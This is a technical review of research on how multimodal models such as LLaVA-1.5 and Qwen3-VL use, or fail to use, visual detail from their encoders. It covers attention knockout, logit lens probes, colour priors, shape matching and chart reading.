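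Whether a multimodal model beats its backbone depends on how one gets answers from the backbone, though. In Chandhok and colleagues' counting test, LLaVA-1.5's written answers scored 81.0%. CLIP scored 49.0% when it matched pictures with captions such as "There are two cats", and 93.5% with a trained linear probe. LLaVA-1.5 therefore beats caption matching by 32 points but trails the probe by 12.5, even though the encoder captured the same information in both cases.

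The gap in recognition is smaller in newer models, and errors in the benchmark labels exaggerate it. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the test images for 625 ImageNet classes. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4% and Qwen3-VL's from 68.7% to 76.7%, while that of the largest SigLIP 2 encoder they tested rose from 84.1% to 87.1%. GPT-4o's gap to SigLIP 2 shrank from about 8 points to 5, and Qwen3-VL's from about 15 to 10. Matching answers outside the list of classes to the nearest class name also raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision's 72-billion-parameter version by 9 points on the original labels. The study left out most of the hard wildlife classes but kept the dog breeds, so these figures are a better guide to dogs than to birds.

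## Blocking attention: how far the language model makes up for weaker features

LLaVA-1.5's language model fails to name most of the dog breeds that its features distinguish, but it might also compensate for poor features. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* by blocking attention between image patches in CLIP's encoder, in the language model, or in both. With the encoder intact, the language model could read the names of small body parts, such as ears and hooves, almost directly from CLIP's features. With attention blocked in the encoder, a large language model made up for most of the damage. But the context it needed was still present in the other patch tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model can restore detail the encoder has dropped.

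### How blocking works

A patch that shows only brown fur could belong to a leg, a tail or a torso. To tell which, a network has to relate the patch to its surroundings, and it does this through self-attention. In each layer, the network computes a score sᵢⱼ for how relevant patch j is to patch i, along with a vector vⱼ that patch j has to offer. Patch i then receives

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

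The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. The other steps in a layer process each vector separately, so information moves between positions only through attention, as *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out for language models.

Setting sᵢⱼ to minus infinity makes the weight aᵢⱼ zero, so nothing passes directly from patch j to patch i in that layer. Suppose a fur patch gives a weight of 0.5 to itself, 0.3 to a patch with a hoof and 0.2 to a patch of grass. Blocking the hoof and the grass leaves it with a weight of 1 on itself. Mor Geva and colleagues introduced this method, called attention knockout, in 2023 to study how language models recall facts. It needs no retraining, but it gives the later layers vectors unlike any in training, which may cause some of the drop in performance.

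### Reading the names of body parts

Takishita and colleagues used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA, and TinyLLaVA. BakLLaVA uses Mistral 7B as its language model, and TinyLLaVA's language model has 1.1 billion parameters. All four models use a 24-layer CLIP encoder. The test set has 567 photographs of people and six kinds of animal, with 2,840 outlined parts.

The models got each photograph without a question and didn't have to write an answer. Takishita and colleagues instead read the vectors at the image positions with the logit lens. This method takes the language model's final step, which normally turns the last layer's vector into a probability for every possible next word, and applies it to vectors from earlier layers. At a patch on a dog's ear, they looked up how high "ear" ranked in the whole vocabulary of V entries, after merging variants such as "ears".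 The score is

1 − log(rank) / log(V)

and each part gets the best score among its patches.

This score reflects a word's rank and is not an accuracy. In these models' 32,000-entry vocabulary, a word in first place scores 1, one in third place 0.89, one in tenth place 0.78 and one in hundredth place 0.56. For one patch, a random rank would score about 0.1 on average, and the best of ten independent random ranks about 0.28.

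With no attention blocked, the average over the seven classes was 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.89 for the 13B version, 0.86 for BakLLaVA and 0.78 for TinyLLaVA. So in the LLaVA-1.5 models, the correct part typically ranked about third among 32,000 entries, although nobody had asked about it.

A high rank for "ear" at the ear would mean less if "ear" ranked just as high all over the dog. Takishita and colleagues partly checked this by labelling every patch with its top-ranked part and comparing the result with human outlines. The 13B model's overlap score was 14.8 out of 100, better than random but below the 22.3 of CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline things. The top-ranked words therefore match the locations of the parts to some extent, though this test used only the model without blocked attention.

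### The four conditions

In the encoder, Takishita and colleagues blocked attention in both directions between a part's patches and the rest of the picture. Patches within the part could still attend to each other, as could those outside it. In the language model, they stopped the part's positions from attending to earlier image positions outside the part. They didn't need to block attention to later positions, because the language model is causal. They published the blocking results as curves, without exact values.

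| Encoder | Language model | Part score in LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 0.89 |
| Open | Blocked | Slightly lower |
| Blocked | Open | Lower, but much closer to the unblocked score than to the score with both blocked |
| Blocked | Blocked | Much lower, with little improvement in later layers |

Blocking attention only in the language model did little harm, and almost none in BakLLaVA. This suggests that patch tokens on a hoof already carry most of what the language model needs to arrive at the word "hoof" when they leave CLIP. Many parts also scored fairly high from the start of the language model. This is a notable amount of local information, given how little CLIP's training rewards attention to single regions.

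Takishita and colleagues also tested CLIP's own text encoder. They restricted the [CLS] vector's attention to a part's patches in the last layers and compared the vector with the text embedding of each vocabulary entry. The scores were far below LLaVA's. They attribute this to the text encoder, as Li, Koh and Du's results would suggest, but CLIP was also not trained with the [CLS] vector restricted in this way.

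When only the encoder's attention was blocked, the language model made up for most of the missing context. This was the more surprising result, because the language model's own attention had seemed almost unnecessary. The two models with 7 billion parameters compensated less. LLaVA-1.5's two versions score about the same on intact features, so the larger language model has an advantage here only when the features are poor. On the shape tasks, larger language models often did better with ordinary features too.

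Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention in only the upper part of the encoder. With the last six layers blocked, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored almost the same as without blocking, while a clear gap remained in the 7B models. LLaVA never uses layer 24, so only five of those six layers matter. With the last 12 blocked, the score fell further, and with the last 18 it was close to the score with all 24 blocked. The more layers they blocked, the later the score rose in the language model, as one would expect if the language model needed extra layers to gather the missing context.

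They conclude that the first six encoder layers extract low-level features that the language model can't replace, but their results seem to suggest otherwise. Leaving those six layers open helps little once the rest are blocked, so exchange in them achieves little by itself. The damage appears when the block extends to layers 7 to 18, in the middle of the encoder. Early exchange may still matter as preparation for those layers, but this experiment can't show that.

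The word "deficiencies" in the title should also be read narrowly. Blocking attention stops a hoof's patches from taking in context, but the leg, the belly and the grass are still represented in other patch tokens, which the language model can use. A CLIP-blind pair might involve a different deficiency. If the encoder produced the same tokens for both pictures, the language model could not recover the difference between them, by the data processing inequality.

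### What happens to each visual token

In *BASIC*, Tang and colleagues instead tracked visual tokens through the language model by finding their closest word embeddings, a method *LatentLens* (2026) calls EmbeddingLens. The closest matches shifted towards fitting words in the early layers, but in the deep layers they were increasingly the end-of-text marker. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to predict an ending at image positions because training gives it no target word there. This may also explain why Takishita and colleagues' part scores dipped in the last two or three layers.

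The words closest to the visual tokens carry much of the picture's content. When Tang and colleagues replaced each token with the embedding of its closest word, the model still described a building with a clock tower.

They then used the improved tokens from the early layers as a training target. For each patch, the target is a weighted average of its vectors in layers 1 to 16 of Vicuna-7B, where layer i has a weight proportional to i². The projector is trained to match this average in direction and in its similarities to the vocabulary. On 30 photographs, two students counted how many of the 576 tokens had a meaningful closest word. The mean count was 74 for LLaVA and 217 for the new model. With the same encoder and training data, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 68.8% on MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, and from 50.0% to 52.5% on VizWiz. It fell from 58.2% to 58.0% on TextVQA, which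 asks about text in images.

If a projector that can't combine patches learns to produce much of what the early layers produce, those layers must largely be putting each token's content into a more readable form. This is consistent with the small effect of blocking attention in the language model when CLIP's features are intact. The students' count is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores, since a meaningful word may still be wrong for its patch.

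### Combining, rewriting and guessing

People use "recovery" for at least three processes: combining evidence from several patches, rewriting information in a more readable form, and guessing a missing detail from what usually appears with the rest of the image.

The compensation that Takishita and colleagues found depends on the other patches, because it largely disappears when the language model can't attend to them either. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, show how far evidence of an object spreads beyond the tokens covering it. They replaced those tokens, 8% of the total on average, with an average visual token before the language model received them. LLaVA-1.5-7B then listed the object in 19.4% of cases, down from 58.1%. When they instead replaced the same number of tokens at random, the rate was 56.6%. Replacing the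 object's tokens and a border one token wide around them lowered it to 11.3%.

Some of the 19.4% could be guesses from the scene, such as a keyboard on a desk. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tried to exclude these by painting the object out of the original photograph and keeping only cases where the models then failed to find it. So the encoder had probably spread some evidence of the object into neighbouring patches, and the language model could still use it.

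Rewriting features adds no information about the picture, but it can make more of the existing information usable. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, found an example in mPLUG-Owl, a model whose training had altered its CLIP encoder. Linear probes were much less accurate at identifying objects from the altered encoder's averaged tokens than from the original CLIP's, but their accuracy rose substantially at the output of the module that connects the encoder to the language model.

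When a language model guesses a missing visual detail, the information it adds comes from its knowledge of the world. For example, converting a photograph of a banana to greyscale removes the hue, and no encoder or language model can recover it from the pixels. A model that labels the banana yellow will usually be right, but it would give the same answer for a banana painted blue if the two greyscale photographs were equally bright.

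Such guesses can also make a probe succeed. Chen and colleagues converted photographs of 708 kinds of object to greyscale, evened out the brightness and trained linear probes to predict each object's typical colour from ten options. They tested the probes on kinds of object not in the training data. The probes reached 41.5% accuracy with features from a small CLIP model, compared with 14.0% for always choosing the most common colour. A probe can therefore use the features to predict a colour that isn't in the image.

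A further test used pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, again converted to greyscale. Probes could still predict an object's typical colour, but they barely beat the baseline at predicting the colour it had in the picture before conversion. A probe's success is therefore evidence of detail from the picture only if the labels can't be inferred from what the object is. The probes on circles and crossing lines meet this condition, because knowing that a shape is a circle doesn't help predict whether it overlaps another.

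Chen and colleagues also asked three multimodal models for the colour of the object in each greyscale picture. The models answered "grey" only 14.9% to 23.4% of the time. This is consistent with the models guessing the colour from what the object is, but counting only "grey" as correct is harsh, since "white" is a fair description of a pale object in a greyscale photograph and "black" of a dark one.

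The language model could also be guessing in Takishita and colleagues' test of body parts. They discarded photographs in which a model still named the animal after they had masked it, which guards against guessing a horse from a stable. But the language model could still guess "hoof" for the bottom of a leg once it has identified the animal as a horse. A picture of a horse with paws would distinguish guessing from recognizing the part itself, but their photographs show ordinary animals.

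### Pictures that contradict expectation

Suppose a model reads the detail correctly in a share s of pictures and otherwise guesses what is typical, and the typical answer is right in a share p. Its accuracy is

s + (1 − s)p

If p is 0.95, a model that never reads the detail scores 95% and one that reads it half the time scores 97.5%, so ordinary photographs barely distinguish them. In pictures where the typical answer is always wrong, p is zero and accuracy equals s, so the same two models score 0% and 50%. Pair accuracy limits the benefit of guessing in a similar way.

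Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built a set of such pictures called Visual CounterFact. They changed the hue in photographs of 575 objects with a well-known colour, keeping the texture and shading. They picked each new colour from the five common colours that LLaVA-NeXT ranked least likely for that object, so a guess by that model would almost never be right.

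LLaVA-NeXT correctly answered questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" for 470 of the 575 recoloured pictures (81.7%) and 472 of the 575 normal ones (82.1%). Most errors were between similar hues, such as gold and orange. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 85.2% on the normal pictures to 83.7% on the recoloured ones, and that of Janus-Pro, another model of about the same size, fell from 86.8% to 82.6%. These models evidently read the colour of a large, clearly visible object from the picture, even when that colour is unusual for the object.

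They had more trouble ignoring the picture. When asked what colour most strawberries are, LLaVA-NeXT was right 84.2% of the time with a normal picture but 37.9% with a recoloured one. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) traced this imbalance to a few attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights. The researchers switched off between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads in five models, including a version of LLaVA-NeXT, using only examples where the model had correctly answered questions about both the usual colour and the object in the picture. After this, 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour changed to the colour shown, but at most 7.5% of the answers about the object in the picture changed.

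The colour results don't mean that models always use the image before guessing from prior knowledge. A blue strawberry is strong evidence against "red", and a greyscale one has no hue at all. Models may rely on prior knowledge more often when the visual difference is small or the picture is very familiar. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with classic optical illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal because of the circles around them. The researchers altered the pictures so that the usual answer became wrong, asked each question in two opposite forms and required both answers to be right. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones.

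Recall doesn't explain the whole drop. On matched pictures without the parts that create the illusion, such as the surrounding circles, GPT-5's score fell from 96.6% to 52.2% after the same kind of change. So about half of its 87-point drop on the illusions would have occurred without a famous illusion to remember. The Qwen models lost less on the illusions than on these control pictures, which suggests that they mainly struggled to detect the change at all.

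## Matching things that have names and things that do not

Prior knowledge can compensate when a model fails to use a visual detail, but it doesn't explain the failure. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, propose that multimodal models turn what they see into words and then compare the words, so details without names go unused. Names do help in their experiments. But Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, used named and unnamed shapes that were more closely matched, and found that about as much detail goes unused with either kind. A thousand training examples were also enough to teach a small model to match shapes it had no names for. A lack of practice at comparing parts of pictures explains these results better than a dependence on names.

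### Six tasks that need only the picture

The puzzle comes from *Hidden in plain sight*, in which Fu, Bonnen and colleagues gave models six tasks that require looking closely but almost no knowledge. In three, one picture has a marked reference point, another has four points labelled A to D, and the model has to pick the one that matches. The match may be the same spot seen from another viewpoint or in different light (low-level matching), the same part of another object, such as the left ear of a different cat (semantic correspondence), or a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance). In the other three, the model has to say which of two boxed objects is nearer the camera, which of two paintings shares the style of a third, or which of three or four pictures shows a different object from the rest.

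They tested four models, each connecting a different vision encoder to Vicuna through a two-layer MLP. One uses OpenAI's CLIP-ViT-L/14, frozen, at 224 pixels, so it closely resembles LLaVA-1.5. For each encoder, they compared the full model's answers with a direct readout, a simple calculation on the encoder's features. To match points, the readout picks the option whose patch features have the highest cosine similarity to those at the reference point. Only the depth readout needed training. They also gave the full model a blank picture to see how well it did from the words alone. The table shows the results for CLIP, in per cent.

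| Task | Chance | Direct readout | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Object affordance | 25 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Depth | 50 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Art style | 50 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Odd one out | 32.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

The readout beat the full model on every task, by 9 to 35 points. Including the picture improved the full model's score by more than about 2 points only on art style. The full model scored 62.3% on depth, but it did almost as well without the picture by guessing from the names of the two objects in the question.

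Fu and colleagues conclude that the encoder is not the bottleneck. Their results support this for depth and low-level matching, but less so for object affordance, where the readout from CLIP was barely above chance and the one from SigLIP scored 24.8%. Either the features contain little information about what an object part is for, or cosine similarity is a poor way to extract it. The point-matching readouts probably understate what CLIP encodes, because they use its last-layer patch tokens, which had no effect on CLIP's score during training.

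The readout's task was also easier than the model's, because the researchers gave the readout the coordinates of the marked points. The model had to find the points and read their labels in two pictures stitched into one low-resolution image. But stitching can't fully explain the model's difficulty, because three models that accept several separate pictures scored only 34.0% (LLaVA-NeXT), 32.0% (Phi-3) and 43.0% (Qwen-VL) on the odd-one-out task.

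For four of the tasks, Fu and colleagues repeated the readout on the projector's output and on successive layers of the language model. The readout generally worked about as well at these stages as on the encoder's features, apart from some sharp drops in the language model's last layer. So the detail reached the language model in a form that a simple comparison could use.

### Tuning one part at a time

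Fu and colleagues tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task to find out which part was limiting performance. Each part had the same number of trainable weights, 16.7 million. Tuning the language model raised accuracy the most on most tasks, although the gains were published only as bar charts without exact values. The odd-one-out task improved less than the others. Training up to ten extra vectors at the start of the prompt, with everything else frozen, made little difference on any task, so unclear wording was probably not the main problem.

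They do give exact figures for how lopsided the answers were. If a model gives answer k in a share pₖ of cases and the correct share is qₖ, the total variation distance is

½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

A model that always answers "A" when the four options are equally common has a distance of 0.75. On semantic correspondence, the distance was 0.337 before tuning, 0.393 after tuning the encoder, 0.391 after tuning the projector and 0.078 after tuning the language model. Tuning the language model largely removed its preference for certain letters. Random guessing would also give a distance near zero, so this alone doesn't show that the model used the picture more. The shift in its attention towards the marked points after tuning is better evidence.

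Training LLaVA-1.5's projector alone was enough in the experiments on flowers and cars, but tuning the language model helps more with matching points. This is probably because naming a flower requires a better mapping from visual features to a word, which a projector can provide, while matching two points requires comparing patches with each other, which an MLP projector can't do.

### Comparing by name

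Shahgir and colleagues try to explain why the language model doesn't make this comparison. In their account, a model matching a bicycle pedal in two photographs labels both points "pedal" and matches the labels. If the point is an unnamed joint in the frame, the model still describes it, but the description may be vague or wrong. In one example, the reference point was at the top of a car's rear window. Qwen3-VL-2B gave that description to two of the four options and picked the wrong one.

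They tested this with three matching tasks, each with four options:

- **Object parts.** They sorted the reference points in SPair-71k, a collection of photographs with marked object parts, into 11,362 questions about parts with well-known names and 11,792 about points without one.
- **Shapes.** The named shapes were ten common ones, such as stars and circles. The unnamed ones were squiggles, smooth closed curves drawn through random points.
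- **Faces.** The named faces were celebrities whom the model could identify, and the unnamed ones were AI-generated people. All were East Asian men, so that a model couldn't match faces by gender or ethnicity alone. An image generator produced new pictures of each person in different poses and light.

The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Shahgir and colleagues also used an untrained readout that compares the language model's vectors at the marked regions, and they report its accuracy at the best layer. The table gives the accuracy of two Qwen3-VL models in per cent, where chance is 25%.

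| Items | 2B, direct | 2B, reasoning | 2B, readout | 8B, direct | 8B, reasoning | 8B, readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts | 36.6 | 57.4 | 68.7 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Unnamed points | 32.4 | 42.2 | 60.2 | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrities | 77.1 | 59.2 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
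| Invented faces | 41.1 | 37.4 | 70.8 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

Both models did better on the named items in every task. Written reasoning lowered the 8B model's accuracy on squiggles by 19 points, which fits the idea that describing a shape that has no name can mislead the model.

To measure how much detail goes unused, Shahgir and colleagues subtract the better of the two answer scores from the readout score. The resulting gap for the 8B model is 3.3 points for named parts but 13.7 for unnamed points, and 0.1 for common shapes but 29.0 for squiggles. For faces, the gaps are almost the same, at 7.6 and 8.4.

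The pattern changes for direct answers. The 2B model's gap is then about the same for common shapes (45.9 points) and squiggles (45.2), and it is larger for named parts (32.1) than for unnamed points (27.8). So on these two tasks, having a name closes the small model's gap only when the model can write the name down. This is good evidence that models match labels when they reason in text, but weak evidence that a missing label explains why they fail when they answer directly.

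The named items were also easier to tell apart by appearance alone. A star and a circle differ more than two squiggles do, and the readout scored higher on named items in all six comparisons in the table. Shahgir and colleagues found the same with paintings. Both Qwen3-VL-8B and the readout matched styles better for artists the model could identify. Names may therefore account for only part of the difference in the models' answers.

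Shahgir and colleagues looked for the names inside the models with the logit lens, the method that Takishita and colleagues used for body parts. At one patch of a star in Gemma 3 12B, the top word was unrelated to the picture until about layer 30, then became words like "triangle" and "pointed", and turned into "star" around layer 34. To compare two items, they collected the top words at each item's patches into sets A and B and computed the Jaccard distance:

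1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the sets are {star, pointed, line} and {circle, round, line}, they share one of five distinct words, so the distance is 0.8. From layer 4 on, named items had larger distances than unnamed ones in both models examined. The model seems to produce names for things it recognises, although shapes that look more different would probably get more different words anyway.

### Teaching the models names for squiggles

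As a more direct test, Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma 3 4B a name for each of ten squiggles. The training used single pictures with questions such as "What is this shape called?", so the models never practised matching shapes between two pictures. The names were words for ordinary objects ("anchor"), people's names ("Mary") or random strings ("5F1FT3"). The table shows how accurately the models matched the squiggles after this training.

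| Model | No names | Random strings | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 29.0 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.5 | 65.1 | 41.0 | 50.5 |

Even meaningless names more than doubled both models' accuracy. When Qwen3-VL-2B wrote out its reasoning, it matched the shapes by name, for example by calling both the reference and option D bricks. A name is therefore enough for the models to use much of the detail they otherwise leave unused.

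But learning ten names also means learning to tell ten squiggles apart. Some exercises showed two shapes and asked which one had a given name. After training, the readout was more accurate at every layer of the Qwen model, so the training improved the visual representations as well as attaching labels to them. A fairer comparison would include a model that practised telling the same squiggles apart without learning any names.

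### Learning to match without names

Shahgir and colleagues also trained the models on the matching task itself, using 1,000 pairs of unnamed squiggles. They then tested the models on new squiggles, mazes, and the original faces and object parts. The table shows Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy when it answered directly.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New squiggles of the same complexity | 28.8 | 98.7 |
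| Much more complex squiggles | 28.7 | 61.4 |
| Small mazes | 36.8 | 99.0 |
| Large mazes | 24.0 | 62.8 |
| Celebrities | 77.1 | 89.8 |
| Invented faces | 41.1 | 60.4 |
| Named parts | 36.6 | 52.3 |
| Unnamed points | 32.4 | 38.1 |

The model had never seen the test shapes, so it can't have memorised names for them. It was also more accurate than the version that had learned object names (98.7% against 86.0%), even though its Jaccard distances were lower, so the higher accuracy didn't come from finding more distinct words for the shapes. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that training on the task taught the model to compare the shapes visually, and that names are sufficient but not necessary for matching.

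The transfer to photographs is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose by 15.7 points on named parts but only 5.7 on unnamed points, although one would expect a purely visual skill to help both about equally. Some of the gain may come from learning how the task works, such as finding the reference point and answering with the letter of the matching option, which would help most with parts the model could already recognise.

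### Shapes matched in size and line width

Zhang argues that the readout in these experiments measures the wrong thing because it compares the marked regions directly, whereas the model has to find them first. When the correct option is an exact copy of the reference shape, comparing the right regions is almost trivial, and Zhang's version of this readout was already close to perfect on the encoder's output. Zhang therefore also trained a probe on the single vector from which the model predicts its answer, to measure how much of the comparison had reached that vector.

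The squiggles and the ten nameable shapes had the same size and line width. On squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of questions correctly and the probe 64%. This gap was within 1.8 points of the gap on nameable shapes. After correcting for the model's preference for certain answer letters, the gap was 21.3 points for squiggles and 19.0 for nameable shapes. In the 2B model, the same correction left a gap of 6.0 points for squiggles and none for nameable shapes, so names may matter a little for that model.

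Even when names were available, the 8B model didn't use them reliably. It could usually name the reference shape, and it could always find the letter next to a named shape. Doing one after the other would have given about 82% accuracy, but the model got 63%, far below the 99.7% that Shahgir and colleagues report for the same model on common shapes. The two studies used different answer formats, and it isn't clear how much of the difference this explains. If the model matches named shapes almost perfectly, as in the earlier study, there is hardly any gap left to compare.

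The model failed at an earlier step when matching object parts in photographs. The probe at the answer position did no better than the model's own answers (43.3% against 43.8%), while a readout of the marked regions did 16.3 points better than the probe. The language model's image tokens contained the information needed for the match, but the result of the comparison never reached the answer.

Zhang traced the comparison to 32 attention heads through which the second picture's tokens attend to the first. Training only the weights that determine where these heads attend, about 0.02% of the model, raised accuracy on object parts from 43.0% to 71.2% with 2,000 examples. With 500 examples, accuracy rose by 23.9 points. The same training on random heads in the same layers reached 67.7%, only 3.5 points below the result for the traced heads. Neither version changed the encoder, so its features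 already held the detail behind the extra correct answers.

### Visual training and problems posed in text

If models mostly translate pictures into words, learning to answer questions about pictures might not change how they handle text. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested whether visual training helps a language model with a problem that is easier to solve by picturing it. They wrote short programs that draw up to eight rectangles and trapeziums, with the lines in random order. The model had to get both the number of rectangles and the number of trapeziums right, working from either the code or the finished picture.

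One study compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL, and Mistral Nemo with Pixtral. The second model in each pair is the first one trained further with images. The multimodal models did well when they were given the picture. When they were given the code, they did about as badly as the text-only models, with or without solved examples and written reasoning. Linear probes on the hidden vectors also found no more information about the counts in the multimodal models than in the text-only ones.

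Singh and colleagues tried LLaVA too, but excluded it because it scored 6% from the picture, compared with 7% from the code and 9% for its original language model. If each number of shapes from one to eight is equally common, as in their procedure for generating the scenes, always answering "one rectangle and no trapeziums" would score 6.25%. LLaVA did no better than that, so its score doesn't show whether CLIP's features lacked information about the shapes or the language model failed to use it.

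They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL by self-distillation, in which one copy of a model learns to imitate another. The teacher copy saw the picture and the student copy saw only the code. Let t_ℓ and s_ℓ be their vectors at layer ℓ at the last position, each scaled to length 1. With L layers and d numbers per vector, the student minimised

(1 / Ld) Σ_ℓ ‖s_ℓ − t_ℓ‖²

Neither copy got a question or the correct counts during this training. Afterwards, the student counted shapes from code considerably better, even in scenes with five to eight shapes, although it had trained on scenes with at most four. The gains were modest when the prompt contained solved examples.

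Singh and colleagues describe this as teaching the model to visualise. A plainer explanation may be that the teacher's vectors contain information about the shapes, so learning to predict them indirectly trains the student to work out shapes from coordinates. The main result still fits the idea that ordinary visual training teaches a language model to use image tokens when they are present and changes little else. But that result concerns text input, so it can't show whether models rely on names when they look at pictures.

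### A habit of naming or a lack of practice

The models may not have been trained on these tasks. Captions and ordinary questions about pictures rarely require a model to find the same squiggle in two places, just as LLaVA's instruction data rarely names dog breeds. Shahgir and colleagues also blame standard training, which they say gives models the habit of naming things. The two explanations differ over whether the lack of a name is itself the obstacle.

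The fine-tuning results favour lack of practice as the explanation. After training on a thousand examples, the model matched new squiggles almost perfectly, and the skill carried over to mazes. If the model had needed a name for each shape, training on other nameless shapes shouldn't have helped so much. Zhang's results also support this explanation, because the model failed to use what it had computed even about shapes with familiar names. So do the near-chance scores on counting line crossings, where the answers "0", "1" and "2" all have names.

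*DepthLM* reports that training also improves depth estimation. Without any change to the architecture or the loss, fine-tuning on text answers, with labels for only some pixels, made multimodal models about as accurate as specialised vision models. The main difficulties were showing the model which pixel a question referred to and allowing for differences between cameras, and neither has much to do with whether an object has a name.

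A lack of practice can't explain every failure, however. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) improved the accuracy of several model families, including LLaVA, without training. Their method highlights the parts of the picture that the model's deep layers already attend to. The models could therefore use some of the previously unused detail with their existing weights.

### What carries over to a frozen CLIP encoder

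Almost none of this evidence comes from the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. Qwen3-VL uses versions of SigLIP 2, and InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Pixtral also have encoders other than OpenAI's CLIP. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder began with CLIP-style training but didn't stay frozen. Singh and colleagues excluded LLaVA, the only model in their study with a CLIP encoder.

The CLIP model that Fu and colleagues tested is the main exception. Its frozen features supported 53.2% accuracy on low-level matching, while the full model scored below chance, so a frozen CLIP encoder can supply detail that the language model doesn't use. But the readout from DINOv2 reached 81.9% on the same task, and 53.6% on semantic correspondence, where CLIP's reached 38.4%. Training the language model better might therefore recover less from CLIP than from an encoder whose features keep local detail more accessible.

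None of these studies compared LLaVA-1.5's performance on named and unnamed items. It might depend on names even more than newer models do, because the first stage of its training rewards the projector only for helping to predict captions. One could train its projector and language model on pairs of squiggles while keeping CLIP frozen, then test them on new squiggles and on mazes. High accuracy would show that CLIP's patch tokens keep the shapes distinct, whether or not the model had learned names for them.

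## Retraining or replacing the encoder: the case of chart reading

In *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, Liu and colleagues ran much the same test with charts instead of squiggles. They trained LLaVA models to read charts, first with the original CLIP encoder and then with one they had retrained on charts. With the original encoder frozen, chart training roughly doubled the average score. Switching to the retrained encoder raised it further, by about a tenth as much.

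Unlike retraining a projector, retraining an encoder can preserve detail that the old weights dropped, because the encoder works from the pixels. It can also make information that the old features already contained easier to use. Either change could explain a higher score. Telling them apart requires knowing how much better training could improve results with the old features.

### Retraining CLIP on charts

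Reading a chart takes several exact steps. To find a country's revenue in 2006 on one line chart, a model has to match a dotted green line to its entry in the legend, find where the line crosses 2006, and read the value at that height on the axis, about 24%.

Liu and colleagues first tested CLIP alone, using the version that LLaVA-1.5 uses. For each chart, CLIP had to pick the true caption from a list that included similar false ones. Its accuracy averaged 25.5% over six test sets, where guessing gets 21.3%. On FigureQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about charts, it got 48.6%, slightly below chance.

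They then retrained CLIP on about 8 million captions, nearly 6 million of them about charts. Most of the source data were questions and answers, which a language model rewrote as statements. One version of the training used CLIP's usual loss. The other gave every image a false caption as well, such as "The number of anaemic children in Malawi in 1991 was 40.6%" where the true figure was 76.3%. If s(i, j⁻) is the score of image i with the false caption of image j, the image-to-text loss (leaving out the scale factor) becomes

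−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(i, i)) / Σⱼ ( exp(s(i, j)) + exp(s(i, j⁻)) ) ]

The false caption has the same topic as the true one, so CLIP can tell them apart only by encoding the value. Average accuracy rose to 41.5% with the usual loss and to 51.4% with false captions. On FigureQA, accuracy reached 64.4% with the usual loss and 82.0% with false captions.

### The same charts with the original encoder

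Liu and colleagues built the multimodal models by following LLaVA-1.5's two training stages and adding a third, with 250,000 chart samples. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the version with a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. The average covers ten tests, including some that the table omits. "Retrained" means the CLIP version trained with false captions.

| Encoder | Chart training | Average | FigureQA | DVQA (easy) | PlotQA | ChartQA |
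|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, frozen | No | 25.9 | 51.2 | 25.8 | 12.6 | 18.3 |
| Original, frozen | Yes | 53.2 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 41.7 | 53.0 |
| Original, unfrozen | Yes | 53.6 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 41.7 | 53.1 |
| Retrained, frozen | Yes | 56.0 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Retrained, unfrozen | Yes | 56.2 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 45.1 | 55.0 |

CLIP's matching accuracy was at chance on FigureQA, but a model using the same frozen encoder reached 78.4% after its projector and language model were trained on charts. Liu and colleagues conclude that poor matching accuracy doesn't mean the features lack the information.

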